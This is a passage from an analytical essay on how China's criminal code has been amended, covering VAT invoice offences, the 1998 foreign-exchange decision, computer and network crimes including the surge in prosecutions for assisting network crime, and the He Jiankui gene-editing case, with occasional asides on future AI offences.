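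The trial court looked at each invoice, found no goods behind any of them, and convicted Zhao and the firm of false issuing. The appeal court looked at the whole chain and found that the purpose was to borrow money, not to defraud the tax office, and that no tax was lost. It convicted only Zhao, of illegally buying special invoices.

Lan thinks the courts disagreed less about Zhao's purpose than about whether to judge each link in the transaction chain separately or the deal as a whole. Tax offices prefer to check every link, because the total will be correct if each link is, while businesses plan a deal as a whole. He argues that the conduct-crime reading made sense in the 1990s, when transactions were simple and the state's technology for tracking invoices was weak, but that courts should now require an actual loss. His argument explains the 1995 drafting well, but it is less convincing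 on why the legislature left the definition unchanged when it amended the article in 2011.

Moving the 1995 offence into the 1997 code could not by itself define its terms. Drafters of an AI offence would also have to choose whether to require a particular purpose or harm. If they punished the making of realistic synthetic images without mentioning either, courts would later have to decide whether the offence covered a parody or a film effect that deceived nobody.

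### The 2024 interpretation

The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate eventually supplied the missing condition themselves, in a joint interpretation on tax crimes that took effect on 20 March 2024. It has 22 articles and sets thresholds for 14 offences, according to EY's *中国税务及投资法规速递* ("China Tax and Investment Express", 2024). It replaced three earlier interpretations and raised the thresholds for tax evasion. PwC's *解读最高人民法院、最高人民检察院涉税犯罪司法解释* ("Understanding the Judicial Interpretation on Tax Crimes", 2024) gives the new thresholds as 100,000 yuan for a "relatively large" amount and 500,000 for a "huge" one. The interpretation also counts more conduct as evasion, such as using paired contracts, one genuine and one for show, according to China Daily's *'Yin and yang' contracts identified as tax evasion* (2024).

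Article 10 excludes false special invoices from the invoice offence if the issuer did not aim to obtain tax by fraud and the state lost no tax through fraud. In *虚开增值税专用发票罪之出罪条款的刑法教义学分析* ("Doctrinal Analysis of the Exemption Clause for the Crime of Falsely Issuing Special VAT Invoices"), Chen Xingliang (2025) describes the resulting offence as a crime of purpose whose purpose the statute does not state. The change does not violate the legality principle, because that principle protects defendants and the change narrows the offence. But the court and the procuratorate made this change by interpretation, and the Standing Committee had never made it by amendment.

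The interpretation also created a new overlap between tax evasion and the invoice offence, because it lists false deductions of suppliers' tax among the methods of evasion. The factory that bought an invoice for imaginary steel made such a deduction. If the sums are large enough, the invoice offence carries up to life in prison, while evasion carries at most seven years and the taxpayer may escape criminal liability by paying the tax late. Ma Chunxiao (2025), in *虚开增值税专用发票罪与逃税罪的界分* ("The Boundary Between Falsely Issuing Special VAT Invoices and Tax Evasion"), reports that the court takes a subjective approach to the distinction and the procuratorate an objective one. Ma would distinguish the offences by how the taxpayer obtained the invoice and whether the state actually lost tax.

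## The 1998 foreign-exchange decision and the move to numbered amendments

The new code took effect on 1 October 1997. On 29 December 1998, the Standing Committee went back to the old method of passing separate criminal laws, with one on foreign-exchange fraud. The crime created by that law remains in force and still has no article of its own in the code. From December 1999, the Standing Committee used numbered amendments instead.

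### Buying dollars with forged papers

In the 1990s China let companies buy foreign currency to pay for imports, but restricted purchases for investing or saving abroad. A company that wanted dollars had to prove the import to its bank with documents such as a customs declaration. The Asian financial crisis, which began in 1997, brought down currencies across the region and made dollars much more attractive to hold than yuan. Zhou Guangquan (2021), a criminal-law professor at Tsinghua University, writes in *法典化时代的刑法典修订* ("Revising the Criminal Code in an Age of Codification") that fraudulent purchases of foreign exchange surged in China at that time.

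Suppose a trading company forges a customs declaration for $2 million of machinery that never arrived, and a bank sells it the dollars. The bank receives the full price in yuan, so unlike the victim of an ordinary fraud, it loses no money. The harm is to the country's reserves and its currency controls.

Clause 1 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Punishing Crimes of Fraudulently Purchasing, Evading and Illegally Trading in Foreign Exchange* (1998) made the fraudulent purchase itself a crime. It covers forged or altered papers, genuine papers used more than once, and "any other means". The sentence is up to five years in prison if the amount is relatively large, five to ten if it is huge, and ten years to life if it is especially huge. The clause gives no figures for these amounts. The fine is 5% to 30% of the currency obtained, so the company in the example would owe the equivalent of 100,000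 to 600,000 dollars, and its responsible managers would go to prison. Anyone who knowingly supplies the yuan is a joint offender.

Most of the other clauses dealt with crimes already in the code. Clause 3 rewrote Article 190, on illegally keeping foreign exchange abroad or moving it there. The 1997 wording applied only to state-owned bodies and carried at most five years in prison. The new wording applies to any company or institution, and its managers face at least five years if the sums are huge. Clause 4 made serious black-market currency dealing punishable under Article 225, the broad offence of illegal business operations. Other clauses likewise applied existing articles and their penalties to people who traded in forged customs papers and to officials or bank staff whose gross neglect let foreign exchange leave the country illegally.

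On 16 December, 13 days before the vote, the government approved disciplinary rules for its own employees. The State Council's *Interim Disciplinary Rules on Foreign-Exchange Violations* (1998) listed nearly the same conduct as the decision. Employees of banks or state trading companies who took part in a fraudulent purchase of 100,000 dollars or more were to be dismissed, and those involved in smaller purchases were to be kept on under probation. Only the legislature could make the conduct a crime.

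### A temporary law with no end date

The drafters considered an amendment in 1998. Zhou quotes Lang Sheng, a former deputy head of the Legislative Affairs Commission, who recalled that they consulted Wang Hanbin, the vice-chairman who had presented the 1997 code to the NPC. Wang preferred a decision because he thought the crime belonged to a particular period. China already let people exchange yuan freely for trade, and he expected it to gradually allow the same for investment. The crime might then be unnecessary, and a separate text would be easier to deal with than an article in the code.

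This followed older practice. Jiang Hui (2023), in *论全国人大及其常委会以决定方式行使立法权* ("On the Exercise of Legislative Power by Decision"), finds that the legislature has used decisions for partial, temporary or emergency rules and for one-off matters. Jiang favours a single procedure for all legislation, since decisions can bypass the formality of the normal procedure and blur the line between lawmaking and the legislature's other powers.

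But the 1998 decision has no expiry date and lasts until the legislature acts, and China still restricts investment flows. The clean-up of December 2025 removed five older decisions on crime that newer law had replaced, but the 1998 decision is not on Shen's list of those removed. No article of the code covers the crime of fraudulently buying foreign exchange, so repealing the decision would abolish the crime. A legislature that expected some form of AI misuse to be short-lived could also use a free-standing text, but it would do well to include an end date.

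Whether the 1998 decision was the last separate criminal law depends on how one classifies the Hong Kong national security law, which the Standing Committee adopted on 30 June 2020. That law can be seen as a later example because it defines crimes of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces outside the code, with sentences up to life. But it also creates security bodies and sets rules for investigation and trial, and it applies in a territory with its own criminal law, where the mainland code is not in force. It does not supplement the code as the 1998 decision does. Zhou, writing after 2020, counts only the 1998 decision, as does Kong Dewang (2024), of Sichuan Normal University, in *刑法修正文本与刑法文本统一* ("The Amended Text and the Unity of the Criminal Law").

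### The first amendment

In 1999 the legislature was drafting two more decisions, one on accounting crimes and one on futures crimes, but it merged them into an amendment to the code instead. The usual explanation is that two more decisions would have begun to scatter the criminal law again, soon after the NPC had unified it, and made it harder for courts to use. Wang's argument from the year before did little to support separate decisions here, since nobody expected accounts or futures markets to disappear.

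The result was the NPC Standing Committee's *Amendment to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (1999), which passed and took effect on 25 December. Its title has no number because numbering began with the second amendment. It created one wholly new crime, hiding or deliberately destroying accounting records that the law requires people to keep, punishable by up to five years in prison in serious cases. The legislature had passed the revised *Accounting Law of the People's Republic of China* (1999) eight weeks earlier, but that law took effect only on 1 July 2000, six months after the new crime.

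The drafters needed hardly any new text for futures. The code already punished insider trading, false market information and price manipulation in securities, so they rewrote those articles to cover futures. They did the same with the articles on unlicensed exchanges and on staff who misuse clients' money. A separate futures law would have had to repeat each offence or refer back to it. When an existing offence covers the type of wrongdoing, as insider trading did, an amendment can extend it to a new market or technology in a few words.

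### How an article goes in

The first clause of the Chinese text adds an article after Article 162, "as Article 162-1". Translators also write such numbers as 162a or 162A. The English version of the amendment wrongly adds two paragraphs to Article 162 itself, so a reader who relied on it would look for the crime in the wrong place.

If the drafters had numbered the new article 163, they would have had to renumber the 290 articles after it, and every earlier judgment or interpretation that cited one of them would have pointed to the wrong crime. The suffix avoids this, and later additions use it too. Amendment VI put false bankruptcy after the accounting crime as Article 162-2, and the terrorism offences now run from Article 120-1 to 120-6. Article 286-1, added in 2015, covers internet companies' security duties.

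The method does not preserve numbering within an article. The first amendment inserted unlicensed securities, futures and insurance business as item 3 of Article 225, and the old item 3 became item 4. A citation of Article 225(3) in a document from before the amendment therefore refers to what is now item 4.

The Standing Committee has passed twelve amendments so far.

| Amendment | Adopted | Main subjects |
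|---|---|---|
| I | 25 December 1999 | Accounting records, futures |
| II | 31 August 2001 | Forest and other farm land |
| III | 29 December 2001 | Terrorism |
| IV | 28 December 2002 | Smuggled waste, child labour, logging |
| V | 28 February 2005 | Credit cards |
| VI | 29 June 2006 | Workplace accidents, company fraud |
| VII | 28 February 2009 | Tax evasion, personal data, computers |
| VIII | 25 February 2011 | Fewer capital crimes, drunk driving |
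| IX | 29 August 2015 | Terrorism, online offences |
| X | 4 November 2017 | Insulting the national anthem |
| XI | 26 December 2020 | Workplace safety, medicines, gene-edited embryos |
| XII | 29 December 2023 | Corruption in private companies |

The amendments differ greatly in size. Kai Katsunori and Liu Jianli (2011) translated the first seven into Japanese in *1997年以降の中国刑法改正法と中国刑法立法解釈の試訳* ("Trial Translation of China's Criminal Law Amendments and Legislative Interpretations since 1997"). In their translation, Amendment II changes a single article, extending a crime of destroying farmland to forest land. Amendment VI has 20 substantive clauses. The amendments' speed varies less than their subjects might suggest. Amendment III came less than four months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but most of the others were not responses to any single event.

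### A text nobody voted on

A numbered amendment is a list of instructions, such as replacing one article or adding another, that someone has to apply to the code to produce a readable text. Publishers did this for years. The legislature's official gazette first printed a consolidated text after Amendment XI.

Kong argues that this text has a weak legal basis. The staff of the Legislative Affairs Commission compiled it, neither the NPC nor its Standing Committee voted on it as a whole, and the president did not sign it. The NPC voted on the 1997 code and the Standing Committee on each change, so Kong considers the gazette version useful but not the one authoritative text.

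The heading of the consolidated code lists the first eleven amendments, the 1998 decision and an August 2009 decision that changed many laws at once, including the criminal code. Kong counts these as different methods of amendment, each with technical faults. The 1998 decision is awkward because only part of it works like an amendment. Clause 3 does, so the compilers could replace the old Article 190 with the new one, but clause 1 created a new crime without giving it an article number.

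Kong's objection probably matters little in an ordinary trial, where a court can check the wording against the amendment, but it would matter more if the wording and the amendment ever differed. He proposes that the full NPC merge everything into the code and adopt it, and that the legislature then choose one method of amendment that does not split the text again.

### One code or several kinds of law

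Zhou counts 138 articles changed, 53 added and one deleted by the end of 2020, which he puts at almost 40% of the code. The code then had 504 articles, or 505 counting the 1998 foreign-exchange crime, and 483 offences.

A numbered amendment has to place each crime somewhere in the code, and the placement can mislead readers. Amendment VIII made it a crime to refuse to pay wages after the authorities have ordered payment, and placed it among the property offences as Article 276-1. Critics complained that the state was using criminal law to collect private debts. Zhou thinks the placement led them to misread the crime, which in his view punishes defiance of an official order and belongs with the offences against public administration.

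In *刑法修正* ("Amending the Criminal Law"), Liang Genlin (2017) of Peking University accepts that new crimes were largely necessary, but thinks that adding them in fragments has damaged both the code's outward form and its internal logic. He considers the 1997 code late in its life and wants a complete revision.

Interest in a revision grew after China adopted a Civil Code in 2020. That November Xi Jinping called for codification in other fields that were ready for it. Zhou wants the legislature to combine the amendments, the 1998 decision and the sound parts of the official interpretations in the revision. He would also fill gaps in the general part, which has no rule on when failing to act counts as committing a crime. Adding crimes one at a time is poorly suited to filling such gaps, because drafters responding to one new harm have no particular reason to settle a question that affects hundreds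 of offences.

Zhang Mingkai, Zhou's colleague at Tsinghua, opposes the single code and wants crimes to appear in the code, in separate laws and in the statutes that regulate each field. According to Zhou, one of Zhang's arguments is that the single code puts the prohibition in a regulatory statute and the punishment in the code, which makes both harder to apply. Zhang also objects to "blank" offences, which leave the forbidden conduct to be defined by rules elsewhere. Article 190, for example, punishes moving currency abroad "against State regulations" without setting out those regulations. Under Article 96, these include State Council regulations and orders, so the government can change what is criminal without a vote in the legislature. Zhang considers the most open-ended blank offences incompatible with the constitutional rule that only statutes may define crimes.

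If Zhang's view prevailed, a future AI Law could define its own crimes and penalties next to the duties it imposed on developers, instead of only referring to the criminal code.

Zhou replies that a regulatory statute also separates its prohibitions from its penalties, usually by several chapters. Moving the crimes into such statutes would not get rid of blank offences either. Even if the Narcotics Control Law contained every drug crime, the courts would still depend on an official list of banned substances, because new drugs keep appearing. This answers Zhang well for things that change quickly, but less well for prohibitions that are stable enough for the legislature to write out in full.

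Zhou mainly fears that every new regulatory statute would create several new crimes. He thinks Chinese institutions already rely too heavily on criminal punishment, and that drafters of regulatory laws tend to raise penalties at the last moment. He also doubts that local judges, whose training varies, could reliably find the right provision across dozens of statutes.

His evidence is the period before 1997, when by his count 107 statutes contained provisions on crime. One of them, the 1992 law on women's rights, made it a crime to employ or house women for obscene acts with others, and required courts to punish it by comparison with hooliganism. That is a poor rule, but not quite what Zhang proposes, because the 1992 clause took both its crime and its penalty from the code, and the clauses Zhang wants would state their own. China's experience before 1997 is better evidence of the dangers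 of scattered and badly drafted clauses than of the dangers of careful ones.

Other scholars would keep the code central but also use other laws to define crimes. Lu Jianping (2018) of Beijing Normal University, in *刑法法源与刑事立法模式* ("Sources of Criminal Law and Models of Criminal Legislation"), would improve the amendments and revive separate laws and criminal clauses as supplements. Xiang Tingting (2024), in *刑法解法典化* ("The Decodification of Criminal Law"), would give crimes in other statutes real content. Even Liang's complete revision of the code would leave room for crimes in administrative law.

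Yang Xingpei (2018) of East China University of Political Science and Law applies the idea to economic crime in *论经济犯罪刑事责任的立法模式* ("On the Legislative Model for Criminal Liability in Economic Crime"). He argues that such crimes change too often to belong in a stable code. He would put typical ones in the statutes that govern each field and the rest in a single Economic Crimes Law. Under his scheme, the crime of fraudulently buying foreign exchange would probably be placed with the foreign-exchange rules, and the legislature could repeal both together.

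## Computer and network offences from 1997 to the present

The 1997 Criminal Code had three articles on computer crime. Two amendments later added five offences to these articles. The last of these offences became one of the most frequently prosecuted crimes in China. China adopted its general statute, the Cybersecurity Law, in November 2016, a year after the newest offences took effect.

### The 1997 articles and the 2000 decision

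The 1979 code did not mention computers. Crashing an office's network without stealing anything did not fit any of its property offences well, and after 1997 the legality principle no longer allowed courts to fill such gaps by analogy.

Article 285 of the new code made it a crime to break into computer systems used for state affairs, national defence or advanced science. Entry alone was enough for a conviction, and the maximum sentence was three years in prison. Article 286 covered disrupting any computer system, deleting or altering its data, and deliberately making or spreading viruses, but only if the consequences were serious. It carried up to five years in prison, or five to 15 years in especially serious cases. Both articles require intent, because neither mentions negligence.

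Article 287 required courts to apply the articles on fraud, theft, embezzlement and other offences to people who used a computer to commit them. It created no new offence, so courts were to punish online theft as theft.

On 28 December 2000 the Standing Committee passed a decision on internet security. It listed online conduct that could be criminal, including spreading viruses, inciting subversion, selling fake goods, defaming people and intercepting their email, and made offenders liable under the existing code. Scholars do not count it among the separate criminal laws because it added no penalties or mental element of its own. In practice, it removed any doubt that existing crimes could be committed online.

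The 1997 articles had a gap. In 2005, for example, a hacker could break into a home computer and copy its passwords without disrupting it. Article 285 did not cover home computers, and Article 286 did not apply because the machine still worked. Prosecutors could charge the hacker with theft if he emptied the owner's bank account, but they had no obvious charge if he only sold the passwords.

### Amendment VII and ordinary computers

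The seventh amendment closed this gap in February 2009 by adding two paragraphs to Article 285. In the translation by Kai and Liu, the first covers anyone who, in breach of state regulations, breaks into other computer systems or uses other technical means to take their data or control them. The offence requires serious circumstances and carries a sentence of up to three years, or three to seven years if the circumstances are especially serious.

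The other paragraph punishes suppliers of tools, with the same penalties. Supplying a program made specially for breaking into or controlling computers is an offence in itself, while supplying one with ordinary uses is an offence only if the supplier knows that the customer is committing such a crime. An AI model that can write both ordinary software and attack code would raise the same problem, and this paragraph is one existing solution.

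In 2011 the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate set the minimum thresholds for criminal liability. It is a crime to take ten sets of login details for payment or securities accounts, to take 500 sets of other login details, or to control 20 computers. Earning 5,000 yuan illegally or causing losses of 10,000 yuan is also enough.

Hacking cases have remained fairly few. Police investigated 2,430 cases and arrested 7,092 suspects between the start of 2022 and late November 2023, according to the Global Times' *2,430 hacking crimes investigated; 7,092 suspects arrested since 2022* (2023).

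### Amendment IX: platforms, preparation and helpers

The ninth amendment had its first reading in October 2014, and the Standing Committee adopted it on 29 August 2015 by 153 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions. It took effect on 1 November, according to NPC Observer's *Amendment (IX) to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*. It made companies liable for the offences in Articles 285 and 286, which until then only individuals could commit, and added three articles covering people who do not do the hacking themselves.

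Article 286-1 makes it a crime for an internet service provider to neglect its legal duties to manage network security, refuse to correct the failing after a regulator orders it to, and thereby cause a serious result, such as the mass spread of illegal content or a damaging leak of user data.

Article 287-1 punishes people who prepare for crime by setting up websites or chat groups to commit fraud, teach criminal methods or sell banned goods, or by posting information for such purposes. It applies even if nobody is cheated or buys anything. Like the 1983 offence of teaching criminal methods, it lets the police act before anyone commits the later crime.

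Article 287-2 covers helpers.

| Article | Since | Conduct | Mental element | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285, first paragraph | 1997 | Breaking into state, defence or advanced-science systems | Intent | 3 years |
| 285, second paragraph | 2009 | Taking data from other computers, or controlling them | Intent | 7 years |
| 285, third paragraph | 2009 | Supplying tools for breaking into or controlling computers | Intent, plus knowledge of the customer's crime if the tool has ordinary uses | 7 years |
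| 286 | 1997 | Disrupting systems, destroying data, spreading viruses | Intent | 15 years |
| 286-1 | 2015 | Neglecting security duties as a provider | Refusal to obey an order | 3 years |
| 287-1 | 2015 | Setting up sites or groups, or posting information, for illegal activity | Intent, with an illegal purpose | 3 years |
| 287-2 | 2015 | Helping others commit crimes through networks | Knowledge of the others' crime | 3 years |

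### Helping with network crime

When the circumstances are serious, Article 287-2 punishes anyone who knows that others are using networks to commit crimes and gives them technical support, such as internet access, server hosting or storage, or helps them with advertising or payments. If the same conduct is also a more serious crime, the court applies the heavier penalty.

The general rules on accomplices already covered some help given to online criminals. But in the National People's Congress translation, Article 25 limits joint crime to people who commit a crime "intentionally" and "jointly", and Article 27 entitles an accomplice to a lighter punishment or none. Someone who rents server space to 500 swindlers may share no plan with any of them, the swindlers may be abroad, and each fraud may be small. A separate offence lets prosecutors charge the helper for the help itself.

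Prosecutors used the offence of assisting network crime cautiously at first. Xie Tiantian (2026), a researcher at Renmin University, traces its history in *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪"主观明知"认定规则检视* ("A Review of the Rules for Proving Knowledge in the Crime of Assisting Network Crime"). In a model case that the procuratorate published for 2018, two men ran unauthorised copies of an online game from servers abroad, and a third man, Cheng, provided technical help through his company. Prosecutors established that the two had infringed copyright and that Cheng knew the servers were illegal. Xie found 2 judgments in 2015, 13 in 2016, 46 in 2017, 76 in 2018 and 194 in 2019.

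In October 2019 the court and the procuratorate issued an interpretation, which made the offence much easier to prove. It listed facts from which a court "may" find knowledge unless there is evidence to the contrary. They include carrying on after a warning from a regulator, charging a clearly abnormal price, supplying tools made only for crime, and often using false identities or destroying data to avoid investigation. The interpretation also defined serious circumstances, any one of which is enough:

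- helping three or more people or groups
- handling payments of 200,000 yuan or more
- providing 50,000 yuan or more through advertising
- earning 10,000 yuan or more from the help
- helping again within two years of an administrative penalty for similar conduct
- helping with a crime that had serious consequences

If investigators cannot establish whether the people helped committed a crime, the helper is still liable when the sums reach five times these amounts.

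### The surge after 2020

On 10 October 2020 the government began a nationwide campaign, known as "card-breaking", against the trade in bank cards and SIM cards. Telephone fraudsters need other people's cards to receive money and hide their identity. Xie counted 741 judgments in 2020 before that date and 2,661 in the rest of the year. There were 23,522 in 2021, 12,551 in 2022, 17,110 in 2023 and 13,069 in 2024.

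Courts publish only some of their judgments, so these numbers are too low. The Supreme People's Court's data institute counted 72,000 assistance cases with 143,700 defendants between 2017 and 2021, according to The China Project's *China's cyber crime problem is growing*. Xie's database has about 27,000 judgments for the same years. The institute counted 282,000 network crime cases in total (China Justice Observer's *China releases judicial big data report on internet crimes*), so roughly a quarter were assistance cases.

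Prosecutors charged 137 people with the offence in 2018 and 130,000 in 2022, according to procuratorate figures in Yang's *Prosecutions for telecoms, online fraudsters skyrocket* (2023). Only dangerous driving, including drunk driving, and theft led to more prosecutions. In 2023, prosecutors charged more than 140,000 people with the offence and about 50,000 with telecom and online fraud itself, according to Xinhua's *China prosecutes over 50,000 people for telecom, online fraud in 2023* (2024).

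Most of these people were not technicians. In the figures Yang reported, 66.3% of suspects had at most a junior high school education and 52.4% had no steady job. China Daily's *Guideline targets cybercrime enablers* (2025) cites court data showing that more than 80% of defendants were under 35 and a third were under 25. The number of suspects under 18 rose from 236 in 2020 to nearly 5,500 in 2022, according to Caixin's *Chinese Minors Suspected of Aiding Telecom, Online Fraudsters Surge Twentyfold* (2023). Prosecutors charged about 5,900 people with a college education in the first nine months of 2023, perhaps one in 20 of the total, although public concern has centred on students.

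Lawmakers had written the article with servers, storage and payment systems in mind. In practice it became mainly a crime of supplying bank cards.

### One bank card and the thresholds

A June 2021 opinion by the court, the procuratorate and the police ministry treated it as serious to buy, sell or rent out five bank cards or accounts, or 20 of other people's SIM cards. In March 2022 officials from the same three bodies agreed that when someone merely hands over a card that fraudsters then use, the circumstances are serious if more than 300,000 yuan flows into the card and investigators trace at least 3,000 yuan of it to fraud.

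Suppose a delivery worker called Lin rents his bank card to an acquaintance for 500 yuan in May 2023. Within a week, 350,000 yuan arrives in the account, and the police trace 8,000 of it to a woman who lost it in a fake investment scheme. Her loss exceeds the 3,000-yuan threshold for criminal telecom fraud, so Lin has helped with a crime even if the police never find the swindler.

The prosecutor must next show that Lin knew. Being paid for the use of a card that anyone can get for free is suspicious, and his bank probably warned him against renting it out. Lin can answer that he trusted the acquaintance, and the court should weigh his age, experience and explanation.

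Lin is below most of the thresholds for seriousness. He helped one person, earned 500 yuan, supplied one card and has no earlier penalty. The 200,000 yuan limit for handling payments does not apply to the 350,000 yuan inflow, because the 2022 rule reserves that limit for people who do more than hand over a card, such as transferring or withdrawing the money. Lin has still committed a crime under the rule for rented cards, because the inflow is above 300,000 yuan and the proven fraud is above 3,000 yuan.

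If only 250,000 yuan had arrived, he would have met none of the thresholds. Under the 2022 law against telecom and online fraud, the police could still have fined him up to 200,000 yuan and, in a serious case, detained him for up to 15 days. If he had also scanned his face to release the money, knowing that it came from crime, prosecutors could have charged him with concealing criminal proceeds, which carries up to seven years in prison. For most kinds of underlying crime, sentences of three years or more for that offence used to start at 100,000 yuan. A judicial interpretation in force since 26 August 2025 raised the figure to 500,000 yuan, according to Huanqiu's *掩隐罪新司法解释明起施行 明确这些入罪标准* (2025).

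Lin controls almost none of the amounts that decide his case, because the swindler determines how much money passes through the card. In one of Xie's cases, a defendant surnamed Xiong sold a bank card and a SIM card for 500 yuan in January 2021. More than 15 million yuan moved through the account, about 500,000 of it from fraud. Xiong surrendered voluntarily and received 14 months in prison.

### Proving that the helper knew

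Xie argues that the rules on knowledge were the main cause of the surge. The article requires knowledge that others are committing crimes through networks. In two model cases published in October 2019, the Supreme People's Court accepted knowledge that a payment channel or a card *might* be used for crime. A model case of January 2021 then relied on the number of SIM cards sold, the profit, and the fraud money that followed. The two dealers in that case had sold about 475 cards, and the authorities did not charge the 150 or so people who had supplied the cards. By September 2022 the court was publicising the case of a man sentenced to 22 months for selling nine bank cards.

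Local courts went further. Some inferred knowledge from the defendant's signature on a bank's standard warning when opening the account, and one from his having seen short videos against card trading. In Henan, a man surnamed Chen lent his card to a cousin's husband, who paid him nothing. A total of 221,695 yuan from seven victims passed through the account. The court sentenced Chen to three months' detention and a 1,000-yuan fine without really addressing what he knew. In Jiangxi, a woman surnamed Zhu gave several cards to her husband, who told the police that she knew nothing. Her lawyer argued that the money on the cards was not the money the victims had lost. The court fined her 10,000 yuan.

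Xie calls this reasoning backwards from the result, because a card plus fraud money in the account was enough to convict. Xie read 146 judgments up to July 2023 in which knowledge was genuinely in dispute, and sorted them into three kinds of overreach. In 98, courts had added new grounds for assuming knowledge. Because the sample contains only cases Xie classed as overreach, it is better evidence of how courts stretched the rule than of how often they did so.

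The legal question is whether the 2019 list creates a presumption or only guides an inference. Under a presumption, a judge who finds a listed fact must also find knowledge, even if unconvinced, unless the defendant proves otherwise. Under an inference, the judge weighs the fact alongside the other evidence, and the defendant only has to raise a reasonable doubt. Xie reads the list as guiding an inference because it uses "may". The officials who drafted it described it as a presumption, and police and courts then kept adding facts to the list. Xie also reports from fieldwork that local police had targets for these cases, and a better reading of the list would not remove that pressure.

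### The retreat since 2024

The authorities began to narrow the offence without changing the article. A 2024 opinion on cross-border fraud provided for administrative rather than criminal penalties for minors, students, and people tricked or coerced into taking part. In July 2025 the court, the procuratorate and the police ministry issued a 16-article opinion on the offence itself, telling officials to be careful in finding that a defendant had the required knowledge. According to an official commentary that Xie cites, some cases had rested only on the number of cards, with no check on whether fraud money had entered them.

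The 2025 opinion was harsher towards organisers. China Daily reports that it treats the use of minors, students or elderly people as serious, along with seven other situations, including cross-border technical support and the use of deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, video or audio). In a Shanghai case published with the opinion, a vocational student surnamed Gao persuaded two others to rent him three bank cards for a scam and made 570,000 yuan. He received an eight-month sentence, suspended for a year. Prosecutors were lenient with the other two, who had earned little and confessed.

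Prosecutions for the offence fell by 61.7% in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Data shifts highlight nation's rule of law advances* (2026), while prosecutions for all crimes fell by 13.9%. The procuratorate's first deputy head, Tong Jianming, attributed the overall decline to less crime, but the change in charging policy is a likelier cause of the much steeper fall in this offence. Prosecutors do not seem to have simply switched charges, since cases of concealing criminal proceeds also fell by more than 20%. In the first half of 2026 they were still applying the new opinion, and charged 32,000 people with telecom and online fraud, according to CCTV News' *最高检：今年上半年共起诉各类犯罪嫌疑人60.3万人* (2026).

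### The offence against platforms

Amendment IX added the crime of refusing security duties at the same time, but prosecutors have seldom used it, largely because a regulator must first issue a written order, the provider must refuse to comply, and a serious result must follow. The 2019 interpretation sets high thresholds for some of those results, such as a leak of 500 items of location, communications, credit or financial data, or 50,000 items of the least sensitive kind. A large company can avoid prosecution by obeying the order, an option Lin did not have.

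In one of the few convictions, a Shanghai court in 2018 gave a small operator surnamed Hu a suspended sentence of six months' detention. He had continued to rent out software for bypassing China's internet controls after the police penalised him and ordered him to stop.

The small number of cases may mean that the crime is useless, or that companies obey orders because of it, and conviction figures cannot show which. Like the blank offences that Zhang Mingkai criticises, the article depends on duties in other laws. When it took effect, those duties were spread across several laws and regulations, and the Cybersecurity Law later brought many of them together. A similar AI offence could be added before an AI Law is passed, but only if some other law already imposed duties on developers.

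### Symbolic laws and catch-all laws

In 2017 the criminal-law scholar Liu Yanhong described China's new network, terrorism and environmental crimes as largely symbolic legislation, meaning laws that reassure the public and express the state's attitude but do little to protect anyone because the authorities rarely enforce them. The description fitted the platform offence and, at the time, the assisting offence, which had produced 61 judgments in its first three calendar years.

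After 2020, critics of the assisting offence, including Liu, made nearly the opposite complaint, that it had become a catch-all. The wording of Article 287-2 had not changed. Interpretations, model cases and police targets can therefore turn an unused, broadly worded crime into a very heavily used one without another vote in the legislature. The legality principle gives little protection against this, since the text already covers "other" technical support and "payment settlement" and leaves "serious" undefined.

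Defenders of the offence reply that online fraud is now divided among many people. One person writes the website, while others host it, find victims, supply cards and move the money, and they may know each other only by screen names. They argue that most of these people would never face a court if police first had to catch the swindler and prove a common plan. The officials' commentary on the 2019 interpretation defended its easier proof requirements as a way to "strike early" at small offenders. Sun Qian, then a deputy head of the procuratorate, told reporters in 2023 that some technology workers used "tech neutrality" as an excuse for supporting crime.

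Xie answers that striking early makes sense against a small gang because it might grow. A person who rents out one card plays only a minor part in a fraud, and arresting him neither reaches the people who finance it nor stops them from finding another card. Yu Haisong, who co-wrote the 2019 commentary, later argued that heavy use of the offence had missed its main targets. In 2024 he suggested that some of these small suppliers should no longer face criminal charges.

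The argument from divided labour is sound for dealers who collect hundreds of cards and for people who sell hosting or software to fraudsters. It is weak for Chen and Zhu, who helped a relative and earned nothing. Xie would limit criminal charges to organised dealers and impose administrative penalties on the people who supply the cards. For students and minors, Xie prefers conditional non-prosecution with a period of supervision. If these young people faced no consequences, dealers would have even more reason to recruit them.

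## The offence of implanting gene-edited embryos

In December 2020, Amendment XI added Article 336-1, which punishes people who implant gene-edited or cloned embryos. The offence is far narrower than assisting network crime. It originated in one scientist's experiment, for which a court had already convicted him under a different article.

### He Jiankui's experiment

On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, told the Associated Press that his team had helped a couple have gene-edited twin girls. The father carried HIV, and the team had used CRISPR, a cheap tool for changing DNA at a chosen point, to disable the CCR5 gene in the embryos. HIV uses the protein this gene makes to enter cells, so disabling the gene may protect against infection, according to *Human genome editing*. Changes made to an embryo can also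 pass to its descendants.

More than 300 scientists signed a joint statement condemning the experiment almost at once, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* A few days later, at an international summit on genome editing, He Jiankui disclosed that the editing had gone "off-target", altering DNA in unintended places. The summit's organisers called the project badly designed and medically unnecessary. China's science ministry imposed sanctions on 29 November, and the university dismissed him in January 2019.

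A district court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, of illegal medical practice on 30 December 2019. All three pleaded guilty. Prosecutors showed that the team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). Two women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies. He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang received two years in prison, and Qin received 18 months, suspended for two years.

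### Why the charge fitted badly

Article 336 punishes people who practise medicine without a doctor's qualification. Prosecutors had mostly used it against people who offered dangerous treatments, and many lawyers thought the court had stretched it by applying it to a researcher. According to Sixth Tone, they doubted that editing an embryo was a medical service and asked whether harm that was still largely theoretical could count as serious.

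The requirement that the offender be unqualified caused another difficulty. An essay published by The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, left open how the law would have treated the team if its members had been medical providers. Chen Xingliang, a Peking University scholar, told Xinhua that even qualified doctors should not break laws and regulations, but a qualified doctor who breaks them is still qualified and so does not meet this requirement.

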